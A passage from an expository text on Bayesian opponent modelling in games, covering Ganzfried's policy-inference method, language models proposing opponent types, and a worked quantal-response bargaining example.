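In poker, a player who folds does not show their cards, so the opponent's policy is hard to infer even if it never changes. One method is to draw a small number of policies from the prior before play starts and apply Bayes' rule only to those. Ganzfried shows that this may never find the true policy, even in rock-paper-scissors, where nothing is hidden. Suppose the opponent plays each move with probability 1/3, and the sample contains these policies:

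| Sampled policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| **B** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| **C** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

The average of the three policies is exactly right. But the opponent plays each move equally often in the long run, so the player becomes certain of A, the policy whose move probabilities have the largest product.

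Ganzfried's own method treats the whole policy as unknown. Let y_i be the probability with which the opponent's policy follows the sequence of actions *i*. The method looks for the policy that maximises

Σ (α_i − 1) · log y_i + Σ log (Σ q_j · y_j).

The first term comes from the prior, which has parameters α_i. The second sums the log probability of what the player saw in each round. Its inner sum covers every sequence *j* that the opponent might have followed in that round, with weights q_j that account for the probability of each deal. If every α_i is at least 1, every local maximum of this function is a global maximum, so a computer can find the best policy by repeatedly making small improvements.

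Ganzfried proves that the result converges to the opponent's true policy. The main conditions are that different policies lead to different observations and that play keeps reaching the relevant decisions. The opponent must also keep to one policy throughout, so the method offers no protection against an opponent that learns. A player who always yields would still not find out what happens after it insists.

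### Hypotheses from language models

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy relied on experts to write the types and admitted that this would be cumbersome in complex settings. A language model can suggest hypotheses instead. *Hypothetical Minds*, an agent that Logan Cross and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a language model to describe other players' possible strategies in words and keeps the descriptions that predict their moves. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* represents policies as computer code, so that a language model can read an opponent's policy and write a reply to it.

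Such systems could propose copying even if nobody had thought of it beforehand. But language models are less reliable at judging which hypothesis the evidence favours. GPT-5.4 chose well in *Beyond Successful Play* mainly when the researchers supplied the right forecast, and the model in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces* often mistook tit-for-tat for constant defection. It is sensible to let the language model propose types and to compute the posterior separately with Bayes' rule. It is easy to invent a rule that fits six moves, so if the model suggests a type only after seeing them, the player should test it on later moves.

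### Little data and new incentives

An expected-utility model is most useful when there is no relevant record. If the player knows only that its opponent is tough and rational, it can use the model to predict that the opponent will insist. A player that used the two fixed types instead, with equal credence in each, could only say that q is 1/2.

The same advantage appears when incentives change. Suppose an opponent follows the quantal response formula with λ = 5 and expects the player to yield with probability 0.6. In the original game, the opponent yields about 27% of the time. If each side starts to lose 2 when talks fail, the opponent yields about 95% of the time, and the player should insist, with an expected payoff of 2.76 instead of 1.95 from yielding. An expected-utility model with the right λ and belief predicts this change immediately. A player who has counted 27 yields in 100 rounds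 and continues the count would need about 240 more rounds before the estimate rose above the new threshold of 3/4, even if the opponent's expectation stayed the same. If the player restarted the count, three yields in a row would be enough, but the player would first have to recognise that the old record no longer applied.

The prediction is wrong if the opponent does not respond to the new loss, as with the two-counter program. A player can allow for this by including on its list both the quantal response type and a type that yields 27% of the time whatever the payoffs. Both types fit the first 100 rounds equally well, so those rounds don't change the player's credences in them. In the first round after the change, the player should insist only if its credence in the quantal response type is above about 0.70. A player with a credence of 0.5 should therefore yield in that round. If the opponent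 yields too, the credence rises to 0.78, and the player should insist in the next round.
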